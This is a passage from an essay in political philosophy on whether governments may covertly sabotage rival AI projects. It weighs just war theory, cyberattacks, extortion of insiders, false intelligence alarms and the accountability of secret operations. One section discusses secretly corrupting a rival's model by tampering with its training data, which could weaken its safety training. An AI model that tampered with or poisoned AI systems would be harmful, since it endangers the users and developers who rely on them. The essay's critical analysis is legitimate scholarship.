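Just war theory also makes force a last resort, and a racing state has an obvious alternative in offering to stop if its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state influences whether its opponents race, so it may have helped to create the threat it now wants to destroy. They use points to rank the outcomes as advocates of racing see them. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these scores, each side does better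 by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. An offer of mutual limits with inspection could change that choice, and a government that has never made such an offer can't claim that sabotage was its last resort.

Better defences are another alternative, though only a partial one. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would protect a country's AI industry from attack, so the country would be less afraid of a rival's first strike. But it would still be vulnerable to an uncontrolled superintelligence built elsewhere.

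### A right that every rival would hold

If the United States has just cause to sabotage a Chinese project because it could lead to domination, China has just cause to sabotage an American one for the same reason. Each could regard the other's preparations for sabotage as a further threat. Luban rejects a general right of preventive war because it would make wars too frequent and routine, but he accepts a narrower right against dangerous "rogue states". That narrower right wouldn't help much here, since Washington and Beijing would each be tempted to call the other a rogue state.

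Dipert agrees that a policy of prevention is acceptable only if the world would have fewer wars and deaths if every nation followed it. He thinks some policies pass this test, and points to simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. One of the most successful strategies is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The simulations support retaliation much better than they support preventive sabotage, because tit-for-tat never strikes first. Tit-for-tat also depends on seeing the other player's last move and having another turn, but AI projects are hard to observe, and advocates of MAIM fear that the loser of the race would get no further turn.

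A right to sabotage AI projects would mostly add to the power of states that already have capable hackers, since many other countries could be sabotaged but couldn't sabotage anyone themselves. Suppose that Brazil built a large data centre and that American and Chinese intelligence agencies both suspected it of hosting a recursion. Either country could probably get inside. Brazil would have the same formal right to sabotage an American recursion but much less chance of stopping it, even though a loss of control would kill Brazilians too.

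It might also push less capable states towards the worst methods. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia, or another nuclear power with a weak AI programme, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If a rival's AI project is a just cause for attack, Russia has that cause as much as the United States does, and it might be able to act on it only with missiles.

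Buchanan and Keohane address the question of who decides whether a preventive attack is justified. They defend preventive force only under rules that protect weak countries, and a state that wanted to attack would agree in advance to be bound by them. It would present its evidence to the UN Security Council, and after the attack an impartial body would check whether its claims were accurate and its force proportionate. The state would face penalties if it had been wrong, and so would states that had opposed a justified attack. They suggest that a powerful state deposit money for compensation beforehand so that it couldn't refuse to pay. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

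This would improve on a government judging its own case in secret, but it fits AI badly. Discussing the evidence in the Council would warn the project's owner, and the United States and China could veto any attack on themselves. Buchanan and Keohane have an answer to the veto for the later review, which the Council could classify as a procedural matter. They have no good answer for China, which would see a coalition of democracies as the United States and its friends. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee disputes their defence of preventive force. Even if Buchanan and Keohane are right, a fair procedure can only test whether there is a just cause.

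### Osirak and the Chinese bomb

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq meant to make bombs for use against Israel, and that an attack after the reactor had started up would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. His case was stronger than most by Walzer's standard, because Iraq had fought Israel repeatedly and didn't recognise its right to exist, and because waiting would have made an attack more dangerous for Iraqi civilians. The weakest part was the claim that Iraq was actively preparing a weapon, since the reactor was subject to international inspection.

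The Security Council rejected Israel's claim of self-defence. Resolution 487, which passed unanimously with American support, strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. The Council evidently thought it relevant that Israel rejected the inspections Iraq had accepted.

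The Israeli attack on Osirak may also have helped to start the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the attack in 1981, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no real weapons programme. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. She calls the effects mixed because the attack also forced Iraq onto slower and more difficult technical routes, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the strike can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Neither side can show what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, though, Israel attacked partly because of a weapons programme that didn't yet really exist.

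The United States, by contrast, chose not to attack China's nuclear programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy and several of his advisers considered a Chinese bomb a grave danger, and officials discussed air strikes and raids by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

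Robert Johnson, a policy planner at the State Department, argued that the danger from a nuclear China didn't justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. He expected China to be cautious, since the United States would remain far stronger. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the debris showed that China had used enriched uranium. An attack planned on the analysts' assumption might have missed some of the facilities that produced the bomb.

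China built a modest arsenal and has never used it in war. With hindsight, the planner's judgement looks much better than the alarm around him. But the Americans could risk waiting because a few Chinese bombs didn't threaten to disable thousands of American ones. Waiting would be riskier if a rival were building a superintelligence that could disable an entire arsenal. The case is evidence against attacking a rival just because it is about to gain a powerful weapon, but we can't infer from it what to do about a weapon that would end deterrence altogether.

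### Evidence and false alarms

Only a real danger could give a rival just cause to attack an AI project. Rivals' fears are enough to make a project destabilizing, but those fears can be mistaken. American analysts misjudged how China made its first bomb, even though uranium and plutonium plants are large, specialised installations, and an AI project is harder to assess.

In an AI Frontiers commentary on observability, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why he thinks such mistakes are likely. First, rivals watch computing power, chips and data centres, which are poor guides to progress because a new algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing power than they expected. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Third, it may be spread across many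 laboratories. Fourth, spying raises tensions, since an agent who monitors a rival's research can also steal it, and spying encourages the rival to hide or lie about its work.

Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project. It could also overlook a new kind of model until it was too late.

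*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic about the present. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, so rivals can probably see a good deal, but the paper warns that this could change.

Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose that 5% of suspected projects are truly destabilizing, meaning that they really would lead to domination or disaster. Intelligence agencies flag 80% of those, and also flag 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspected projects:

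| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspected projects | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects are dangerous. If a state attacked all 135, about 70% of its targets would not be dangerous, and it would still miss ten dangerous projects.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first one, the share of suspected projects that are dangerous. If that share were half, about 89% of the flagged projects would be dangerous. A defender of MAIM could argue that half is more realistic, because very few organisations can afford a frontier project and a state would suspect only the most worrying of them. But nobody has yet observed a project that led to domination or disaster, so no government can reliably estimate the share.

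Confirmation from a second agency would make a warning more reliable. If the second agency were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 32 dangerous projects and nine or ten harmless ones, so 77% of their joint warnings would be right. But requiring both to agree would mean missing 18 of the 50 dangerous projects instead of 10. In practice, two agencies relying on the same satellite photographs of chip deliveries would often make the same mistake.

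Some would say a 30% chance is enough to justify sabotage, because a wrongly sabotaged company loses months of work, whereas everyone might lose their lives or freedom if a superintelligence is missed. The standard of evidence should depend partly on how much damage the attack would do, just as police need less evidence to stop a car than a court needs to imprison the driver. Still, the people working on the 95 harmless projects have done nothing to make themselves targets. A government that accepts such odds also has to accept that its rivals may attack its own harmless projects on equally weak evidence. A 30% chance is plainly too low to justify missile strikes. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI will ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for when to attack.

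Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the talks and inspection they propose would improve visibility. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but they would also take hardening and a refusal to talk as proof of belligerent intentions. A government under sabotage has an innocent reason to let fewer foreigners in.

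Governments have misread secrecy before. In 2003, American officials took Iraq's evasiveness with weapons inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and those supposed weapons were their chief justification for invading. Nine months later, Buchanan and Keohane observed that the United States had not shown that the weapons existed or that it had had good reason to think they did.

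## Whether sabotage is more acceptable because it does less harm

A government with only a moderate case against a rival's AI project might still defend sabotaging it by arguing that sabotage kills nobody and the victim can recover. Philosophers debated this defence long before anyone proposed MAIM, mostly in discussions about drones and Stuxnet.

### The case for bloodless means

Dipert (2010), in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, observed that most cyberattacks would probably kill nobody. Even a massive power failure wouldn't kill many people at once, apart from patients on life support without backup power. An attacker could also make the damage reversible by keeping a remedy and handing it over when the dispute ended. The only comparison he could find in ordinary warfare was a chemical weapon developed together with its antidote. He concluded that if a preventive attack is ever justified,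 it will probably be something like a cyberattack.

Stuxnet made others more enthusiastic about cyber warfare. Lucas (2011), who held a chair in ethics at the US Naval Academy, lectured at Oxford on "permissible preventive cyber warfare" the year after Stuxnet's discovery. *The values and moral quandaries of cyber war*, a piece about his work in The Christian Century, suggests that Stuxnet's precision could make it one of the most ethical weapons so far. *The Ethics of Cyber Attack* (2020), in the Journal of Military Ethics, cites the philosopher Ryan Jenkins for the view that cyberwar is an ideal form of war and may even be morally obligatory. Denning and Strawser also argue in *Moral Cyber Weapons* that armed forces can have a duty to prefer hacking to bombing. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, where both worked, their reason is that hacking puts the attacker's own troops, the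 enemy and bystanders at less risk.

These arguments are strongest when a state is going to attack anyway and has good reason to. If a commander must disable a radar station, hacking it is better than bombing it with people inside. But a state that fears a rival's AI project could also negotiate or leave the project alone, and sabotage does more harm than either. And if missile strikes are probably unnecessary, as Hendrycks and colleagues think, a saboteur usually can't defend sabotage by saying it replaced a missile strike.

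Reversibility also matters less in a race. If hackers lock a developer's files and later hand over the key, the developer gets back the files but not the lost weeks. The sabotage was meant to cause that delay. Some attacks also destroy the files. *The Ethics of Cyber Attack* notes that the Shamoon malware wiped 30,000 hard drives.

Stuxnet's makers targeted it carefully, and it lay dormant on nearly all the computers it infected. Rowe, in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, still considers it a problematic attack and disagrees with those who praised it as "clean". Its makers couldn't recall it and had to trust that it would stay harmless on machines they had never seen.

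Even Lucas's approval has conditions that few attacks on AI would meet. He would allow a preventive cyberattack only if it was aimed mainly at military infrastructure, reduced an enemy's ability to launch highly destructive attacks, and did little or no damage to civilians or their infrastructure. The attacker must also have tried every reasonable alternative. Natanz was a state plant that many governments suspected of serving a bomb programme, whereas a frontier AI project usually belongs to a company, and most of its customers want help with software or office work.

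### Limited force and the risk of war

In a later preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer distinguished war from "measures short of war", such as no-fly zones, pinpoint air strikes and CIA operations. He thought it common sense that these measures, which international law may treat as acts of war, are very different from a full-scale attack because they lack its unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He called the ethics of such measures *jus ad vim*, the just use of force, and wanted it to be somewhat more permissive than the ethics of going to war.

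Brunstetter and Braun, in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), tried to turn this suggestion into a set of principles. They would let a state use limited force against wrongs too small to justify a war, such as an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of its citizens, but require it to take more care to protect bystanders. An army at war may sometimes attack even when it foresees civilian deaths. A state using limited force has much less justification for doing so, because the provocation is smaller and its weapons should be more accurate.

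They still require an imminent threat that policing can't deal with, and an unfinished AI model doesn't pose one. The closest case to MAIM they discuss is a state that is about to acquire weapons of mass destruction. They think limited force might be right then, but leave open what a state may do when the danger is further off.

Brunstetter and Braun also add a condition to the traditional list, that limited force must be unlikely to start a war. If war is likely, the state must meet the stricter standard for going to war and keep reassessing the risk. Brunstetter developed the idea in a 2021 book, *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*. According to the review essay *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022), he proposes a "Rubicon assessment", in which leaders who have already decided that some force is justified ask how much they can use without setting off a conventional war.

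MAIM's escalation ladder fits this condition badly. Brunstetter and Braun want a state to work out the most force it could justly use and stay within that limit. They explicitly reject starting at one level and escalating from it, which is how a ladder works. The condition also conflicts with deterrence, which may depend on the rival's fear of more serious measures. A government that convinced its rival it would never go beyond spoiling training runs would satisfy the condition but lose much of its power to deter.

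Brunstetter and Braun allow an exception to their condition. If Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons, and limited force had a good chance of preventing this, they think a state should try it even if failure would lead to war. Advocates of MAIM who regard superintelligence as at least as dangerous as an Iranian bomb might apply this exception to a rival's AI project, and the condition would then restrain nobody in the case where it is most needed. But the exception requires a good chance of removing the threat, and delaying the project by a few months doesn't remove it.

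Frowe (2016), in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim*, argues that limited force doesn't need principles of its own. A government considering any use of force already has to ask whether the harm would be proportionate to the good, and the risk of starting a war is part of the harm. If a missile strike has a 2% chance of starting a war that would kill 100,000 people, the harm to be weighed includes 2,000 expected deaths. She also denies that a weapon becomes more discriminate by harming fewer bystanders. Discrimination means aiming only at combatants, so even a very accurate attack on a civilian is indiscriminate.

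Brunstetter's rejoinder, *Jus ad Vim* (2016), says that Frowe relies on a "revisionist" theory, which judges violence in war by each person's responsibility and rights. He thinks this theory is too impractical for the grey area between policing and war, where American drones operate. Frowe answers in the same exchange that none of her objections depends on the theory, and that morality covers this area even though the law may neglect it. Others are closer to Frowe. An essay in Providence (2021), an American magazine on Christianity and foreign policy, argues that limited force is still war but that the old principles need renegotiating for it. Cook's reply to Dipert, *'Cyberation' and Just War Doctrine*, argues that cyberwar differs from other warfare mostly in degree.

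Frowe seems right that proportionality already covers escalation, but a separate condition is still useful because it can set a fixed limit on the risk of war. Without that limit, a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk, and someone who believes that sabotage might save humanity will always see a large enough benefit. Her point about discrimination raises a more serious problem for sabotage of AI. A software fault that ruins only one company's training run is perfectly accurate, but the saboteur is still deliberately harming civilians.

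### The same delay caused in three ways

Suppose a company is training a powerful model and a rival government wants to delay the training by six months. Assume that the government's reasons are equally good whatever method it uses, that every method causes the same delay, and that nobody dies.

In one version, the government's hackers plant a hidden software fault. The training run fails, and the company needs six months to find the fault and start again. Its owners lose money and its staff lose half a year's work. The company's own country also has a complaint, since a foreign government has secretly overruled it about what its citizens may build. Because nobody knows about the hackers, an innocent person could be blamed, such as the engineer who wrote the surrounding code, and she could lose her job.

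Now suppose the government can't get into the company's computers, so its agents approach an engineer whose brother lives in their country. They tell her the police will arrest him unless she plants the fault. She does it, and the company suffers the same loss as before. But the government has also wronged the engineer and her brother, much more seriously than it wronged the shareholders. She has to deceive her colleagues for months, and she may go to prison if they catch her. Otherwise, the agents can come back with another demand.

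In the last version, the government fires a missile at the company's data centre on a night when the building is empty. The owners lose the building as well as the training run, people living nearby are terrified, and their country has suffered an open attack. But no engineer gets the blame, and the company knows whom to ask for compensation. The worst thing about the missile is the risk that a guard or an electrician might have been inside, and that the attack could start a war that kills people with no connection to the company.

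If we could be certain that the building was empty and that no war would follow, the extortion would be a worse wrong than the missile, even though only the missile is an armed attack in law. In practice nobody could be certain of either, so the missile would usually be the worst choice. The hidden fault is the best choice because it is less likely than the missile to start a war and, unlike the extortion, doesn't involve the government using anyone as a tool. It doesn't spare any lives by comparison, since nobody dies in any version.

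### Extorted insiders

The covert rung of the escalation ladder includes what Hendrycks and colleagues call "extorted insiders", who might work in a chip factory or an AI company. Extorting an engineer might not legally count as force between states, but it still harms the engineer in a way that matters more than the loss of a building.

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that physical security is a basic right, because nobody can fully enjoy any other right while someone can credibly threaten them with violence. On this view, agents who threaten to hurt an engineer's brother violate her security and his, even if they never touch him. Threatening him with prison is almost as bad, since it uses his liberty to coerce her. Threatening to publish her medical records is less serious, but it still exploits her private life to take away most of her choice.

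Governments can also recruit insiders without coercing them, though doing so may still be wrong. An engineer who takes a bribe wrongs her employer, but she could have refused and been no worse off. Another might sabotage her company's project for free because she thinks it is reckless.

The argument that frightening one engineer does less harm than a war would be hard to answer only if a government had to choose between extorting her and starting the war. It would first have to rule out hacking, bribery, negotiation and doing nothing. The same argument would also justify its agents in kidnapping her child if threatening her brother didn't work.

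Extortion would harm many researchers whom no agent ever approached. Many of the Chinese nationals in American AI research presumably have relatives in China. If American companies learned that Chinese agents were threatening such relatives, they would have reason to distrust all these researchers. Thousands of people could lose jobs or promotions because someone might extort them.

### Harms that a count of deaths leaves out

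*The Ethics of Cyber Attack* repeats a 2014 count that found no deaths from cyberattacks. Such counts were likely to miss people who died because a service stopped working. In June 2024, criminals attacked a company that processed blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

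Dipert therefore wants to judge cyberattacks by how much they stop people's systems from working, as well as by injuries and broken objects. Attacks on AI could cause a lot of disruption, because companies often use the same chips to train models and to run them. A data centre that is training a new model this month may be running models for hospitals, banks and schools next month, or may already be doing so in another hall. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare data centres that only run consumer services, and hope that inspection will help to identify them. That does little for customers who share a building with the suspicious project. Moving the data centre to a desert would protect a city from an explosion, but the city's hospitals would still lose any service they depended on if an attack shut the data centre down.

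The harm a delay does also depends on the company's finances. A large company can repeat a failed training run and report weaker results for the quarter. A start-up that has spent its last investment on the run may have to close, and its employees would lose their jobs because of a dispute between two governments.

Treating an AI company as a military threat may also endanger its employees. *The Ethics of Cyber Attack* cites a warning by the ethicists Adam Henschke and Patrick Lin that employees of companies such as Google and Microsoft could become legitimate targets if they take part in military operations, even unintentionally. Unlike a soldier, a programmer who took a job improving translation software has not accepted the risk of being attacked, and may not know that the army uses her work.

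Secretly corrupting a model can be much worse than stopping it from working, because the owner still has a finished model and may sell it without knowing that it is faulty. A vandal who lets the air out of your tyres makes you late for work, but if he loosens your wheel nuts, you may not find out until you are on the motorway, where people in other cars are in danger too.

Suppose hospitals ask a corrupted model a million questions a day, and the sabotage causes one dangerous answer in every 100,000. Ordinary testing would probably miss an error that rare, but the model would give ten dangerous answers a day, or about 1,800 in six months. Doctors would catch many of them. The saboteur would still be responsible for the rest, and would be the only one who knew what had caused them.

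Corrupting a rival's AI could also increase the risk of losing control of it, which is the danger the sabotage was supposed to prevent. Developers use training to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a saboteur who tampers with the data can't be sure of damaging only the model's intelligence. If the company then uses the model to help design its successor, the successor may be affected too. Because the government would have hidden the sabotage, the developers would be trying to control a less reliable model without knowing it had been corrupted.

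### Whether governments would use it too often

A government might approve planting a software fault much more readily than firing a missile. Brunstetter and Braun saw a similar pattern with drones. The United States carried out six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan under President Obama as before, and widened its targets from senior leaders to people whose behaviour looked suspicious. Some of the increase may have spared lives, because Obama was also trying to replace large wars with smaller operations, but that doesn't easily explain the wider targeting. They quote the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who thinks states should be reluctant to use political violence on any scale and sees no need for a more permissive theory.

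The historian Samuel Moyn makes a related objection in *Humane*, which *But Is It Good Enough?* reviews alongside Brunstetter's book. He argues that making war gentler has helped people accept that it never ends. When the Obama administration promised near-certainty that a strike would kill no civilians, many critics stopped asking whether it should be striking at all. Brunstetter shares this worry and proposes a presumption against escalation and a predisposition towards "maximal restraint". These are good maxims, but the officials tempted to use force would be the ones applying them.

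The missile strike in the earlier example had a 2% chance of starting a war that would kill 100,000 people, which is 2,000 expected deaths. If a hidden software fault has only a 0.1% chance of starting the same war, it means 100 expected deaths. A government that plants one fault instead of firing one missile therefore does much less expected harm. But if it plants thirty because they seem harmless, the expected deaths rise to 3,000, and all of them are additional if it would never have fired the missile. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but even "bloodless" sabotage has an expected death toll if it carries any risk of war.

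Some factors limit how often states would use sabotage. Sophisticated sabotage can be expensive, and Stuxnet reportedly cost about $300 million. Dipert also points out that victims can often repair the damage and block the malware within days of finding it, so attackers have a reason to save their best tools for important occasions. These limits apply less to crude attacks, and Dipert expected long periods of low-level cyberwar among many states, which he called a "Cyber Cold War".

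Telling governments to keep their sabotage proportionate probably won't prevent this. Jenkins (2017), in a review of Lucas's *Ethics and Cyber Warfare*, notes that states may agree on the principle of proportionality and still disagree about every particular case. Washington could call a ruined Chinese training run a measured response while Beijing calls it an outrage, even if both accept the principle. Simple limits on methods would be easier to apply, because people can usually find out whether a hospital lost its computers, even when they can't agree on how much an AI model threatened the world.

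### Minimum conditions

A government that sabotages an AI project should at least meet these conditions:

1. **No killing.** It must have good evidence that nobody will die, including people who depend on the same power supply.
2. **No extortion.** It may not threaten anyone, or anyone's family, to make them take part.
3. **No loss of essential services.** Hospitals, emergency services, banks and utilities must be able to carry on.
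4. **No corrupted system left in use.** The owner must learn that the model is unsafe before anyone relies on it.

Meeting these conditions doesn't make sabotage right. The government still needs a just cause and must keep the risk of war low. But the conditions alone exclude much of what Hendrycks and colleagues describe, including extorting insiders, attacking power plants that also supply towns, and secretly weakening any model that its owner then releases. A government could still halt a training run on chips that serve nobody else, or burn out those chips, provided nobody was hurt.

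The last condition is the most awkward for a saboteur. If a training run fails completely, no warning is needed, because no company will sell a model that doesn't work. But if the damage is subtle, the government has to tell the company about it, and even an anonymous warning will let the company know that somebody attacked it.

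## Whether secrecy lets states escape accountability

Even after an anonymous warning, the company couldn't ask who had decided to attack it, what evidence they had, or who would pay for the damage. A government is accountable for an act when people know what standards it has to meet, somebody is entitled to ask whether it met them, and it faces consequences if it didn't. A restaurant is accountable for its kitchen because hygiene rules are published and an inspector can enter to check them and close the restaurant if it breaks them.

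Accountability also depends on who gets the explanation. A government that sabotages a foreign AI project may owe one to its own legislature and courts, its own public, the state it injured, and the people it harmed. Explaining the sabotage to one may be no use to the others. For example, a president could tell eight members of Congress everything about a ruined training run in Shanghai, but an engineer who lost her job over it would still think it was her fault.

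Secrecy alone can't be the objection to covert sabotage, because an act can be right even when nobody can hold the person who did it to account. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a scientist at the German company Siemens, secretly gave the British embassy in Oslo details of Germany's military electronics. Nobody had authorised him, but the Oxford philosopher Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, thinks he was justified.

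### The complaint against secret sabotage

The complaint has five steps:

1. A state that deliberately harms people abroad owes them, or their government, a justification.
2. They can demand one only if they know that somebody harmed them and who it was.
3. A state that uses covert or clandestine sabotage tries to keep them from knowing this.
4. It therefore tries to avoid having to give a justification that it owes.
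5. That is a further wrong, unless the state has a good reason for secrecy and answers for the act in some other way.

Soldiers wear uniforms, so the victims of an attack usually know whose army it was, and their government can protest or claim damages. This is a reply to anyone who doubts the first step because armies at war don't explain each attack to its victims.

The third step raises the question of whether hiding an attack wrongs the victim or merely inconveniences him. In *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, Beitz (1989) criticised American covert operations as often manipulative and sometimes anonymous. He cites the political theorist Robert Goodin, who defines manipulation as using power deceptively and against the presumed will of the person subjected to it. A hidden software fault fits this definition better than a missile strike does, because it deceives its victims as well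 as going against their will. Engineers acting on the false belief the saboteur has given them may add to the damage by rewriting sound code or abandoning a good idea.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test that applies to the fifth step. He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if making the principle behind it public would defeat its purpose. Someone who borrows money without intending to repay it fails the test, because nobody would lend to him if he said so.

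One of Kant's examples is close to MAIM. He thought that countries may not jointly attack a neighbour that has done them no wrong just because it has become powerful enough to frighten them. If they announced that principle, the powerful country would attack them first, and they would have hastened the danger they feared.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that they predict the opposite. If every state announced that it would sabotage a bid for dominance, perhaps none would make one. Their principle would then need publicity to work, and Kant held that any principle which needs publicity to achieve its purpose is consistent with justice. That seems too generous, because a protection racket also needs shopkeepers to know what happens to people who don't pay. Kant was more careful about his main test, warning that a policy can pass it and still be unjust, because a state with overwhelming power has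 no need to hide its intentions.

Kant also called espionage an "infernal art". Fabre disagrees, and argues that spying, including hacking, can be justified when it is a necessary, effective and proportionate way to prevent violations of people's fundamental rights. She leaves sabotage out of her argument. According to a review of her 2022 book, *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, she bases a country's right to keep secrets on its people's security and their right to govern themselves.

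Either reason could justify some secrecy about sabotage. A government might fairly refuse to reveal how its hackers got into a rival's network, because it may need to get in again, but never admitting to the intrusion would be harder to justify. If secrecy is supposed to protect citizens' right to govern themselves, a government can't easily defend hiding from them a decision that might start a war.

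Officials whom nobody can question have little reason to report that an operation failed. This is a problem even for "realists", who might dismiss questions of accountability but still want to know whether an operation worked. *Managing Covert Political Action*, an article from the CIA's own journal, describes realism as a tradition, influential in the Cold War, that tends to keep morality out of foreign policy.

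### A public policy and deniable acts

Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to be public, but they also recommend developing cyberattacks that leave few visible signs and disrupt projects with "minimal diplomatic fallout". A state could do both by announcing the policy and denying each attack, but a public policy may not make the state accountable for attacks it carries out in secret.

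Police forces do something similar when they announce that they use unmarked cars to catch speeding drivers but don't say where the cars are. But a driver they catch gets a letter with the time, the place and her speed, and she can contest it in court. Suppose instead that a town announced it would slash the tyres of dangerous drivers, but never said how it decided who was dangerous and never admitted to slashing anyone's tyres. A driver who found her tyres slashed would know about the policy, but she couldn't tell whether the town or a vandal had done it. If the town had confused her with somebody else, she would have no way to correct the mistake.

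MAIM is more like the tyre-slashing. States have not agreed what makes a project destabilizing, and nobody would tell the victim that its project had been judged destabilizing. Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely to continue. A wrongly attacked company is best able to show that its model was harmless, since it has the records. If the saboteur never admits the attack, the company has no reason to send it those records, and the saboteur may misjudge the next company in the same way.

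"Diplomatic fallout" is also a large part of how states hold each other accountable. It includes protests, expelled diplomats, demands for compensation and awkward questions at the United Nations. An attack might cause little fallout because there was little wrong with it, or because the victim doesn't know whom to blame, and only the first reason counts in the attack's favour. Secrecy may sometimes help prevent escalation, since a government under less public pressure can more easily choose not to retaliate. But a saboteur could keep much of that benefit by staying silent in public and privately admitting responsibility to the victim's government.

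Gregory Treverton, who had worked for the Senate committee that investigated the CIA in the 1970s, suggested a practical version of the publicity test. Treverton (1989), in *Imposing a Standard*, proposed that a president considering a covert operation ask four questions:

- Could it stand exposure halfway through?
- Does it contradict the government's open policy?
- What signal will it send, and to whom?
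- What happens if the first attempt fails?

A state that had announced MAIM would do well on the second question, because sabotage would be its open policy, but it would do worse on the others. If an operation came to light after three weeks, the government would have to explain why it had chosen that company, and perhaps why its agents had threatened an engineer's brother. A clandestine operation that worked would send no signal. And since developers can usually restore a saved copy of the model, the first attempt will often fail, so the government would need to decide beforehand whether it was prepared to escalate.

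### What American law requires

The United States has unusually detailed laws on covert action, most of which Congress passed after scandals. In 1974 Congress barred the CIA from carrying out covert operations unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress. Two years later, the Church Committee, the Senate committee that Treverton worked for, still saw a "basic tension—if not incompatibility" between covert operations and constitutional government (quoted by Beitz).

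The Iran-Contra affair showed that a president could easily avoid these rules. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered officials not to tell Congress. Congress found out ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

Congress tightened the law in 1991. It defined covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government doesn't intend its role to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The president must sign a written "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding can't approve an operation retrospectively or authorise anyone to break the Constitution or an American statute, but the law doesn't mention international law.

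The president must normally inform the House and Senate intelligence committees before a covert operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, or delay notice and explain why later. The committees can object in private or try to cut off an operation's funding, but they can't veto it, and their members can't tell voters what they objected to. The law therefore makes the president accountable to a small part of the legislature and hardly at all to the public. It is still useful because a president who has signed a finding authorizing an operation can't later claim not to have known about it.

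William Colby (1989), who ran the CIA from 1973 to 1976, argued that constitutional decision-making gave covert action an ethical as well as a legal basis, and that each operation should also count as self-defence and be proportionate. Beitz objected that Colby's idea of self-defence was extremely elastic. The same problem would arise with MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja also describe sabotage as self-defence. A committee can't use self-defence to rule out an operation if the term can cover stopping any foreign project that worries the president.

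The law also has a large exemption. The armed forces don't need a finding for "traditional military activities", and lawyers argued for years about whether these included secret hacking outside a war zone. In 2018 Congress largely settled the argument in the military's favour by declaring that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts if, for example, it is part of a plan approved by the president or the defence secretary, or is meant to deter cyberattacks on the United States. Under the act, an operation is clandestine when the government doesn't intend to acknowledge it, so the exemption also covers attacks that the victim notices.

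If CIA hackers are to corrupt a Chinese training run, the president has to sign a finding, and the intelligence committees normally hear about it in advance. Military hackers who do the same thing, and cause the Chinese company the same loss, can probably rely on the exemption. A separate law requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees, but only within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation. Extorting an engineer would probably still need a finding, since the 2018 act applies only to cyberspace.

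Congress didn't always know what rules the military was following. In 2018 President Trump signed a secret order that reportedly let the military carry out some cyberattacks without White House approval for each one. Congress had to pass a law the next year to make the administration show the order to the defence committees.

The best argument for the exemption is speed, since a commander who finds a way into an enemy's network may lose access overnight. That argument is less persuasive for AI projects, because a training run lasts weeks or months. The law on covert action also already lets a president act at once in an emergency and put the finding in writing within 48 hours.

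Even perfect American oversight would cover only one side. China has no independent legislature or opposition party that could question its intelligence services. If two states sabotage each other and only one has to explain itself, the system as a whole is not very accountable.

### The *Rainbow Warrior* and Stuxnet

On the night of 10 July 1985, French secret agents used two bombs to sink the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship owned by the environmental group Greenpeace, in Auckland harbour, New Zealand. Greenpeace had been about to sail it to a protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Fernando Pereira, a photographer on board, drowned. France denied any involvement, and an official French inquiry cleared the government in August.

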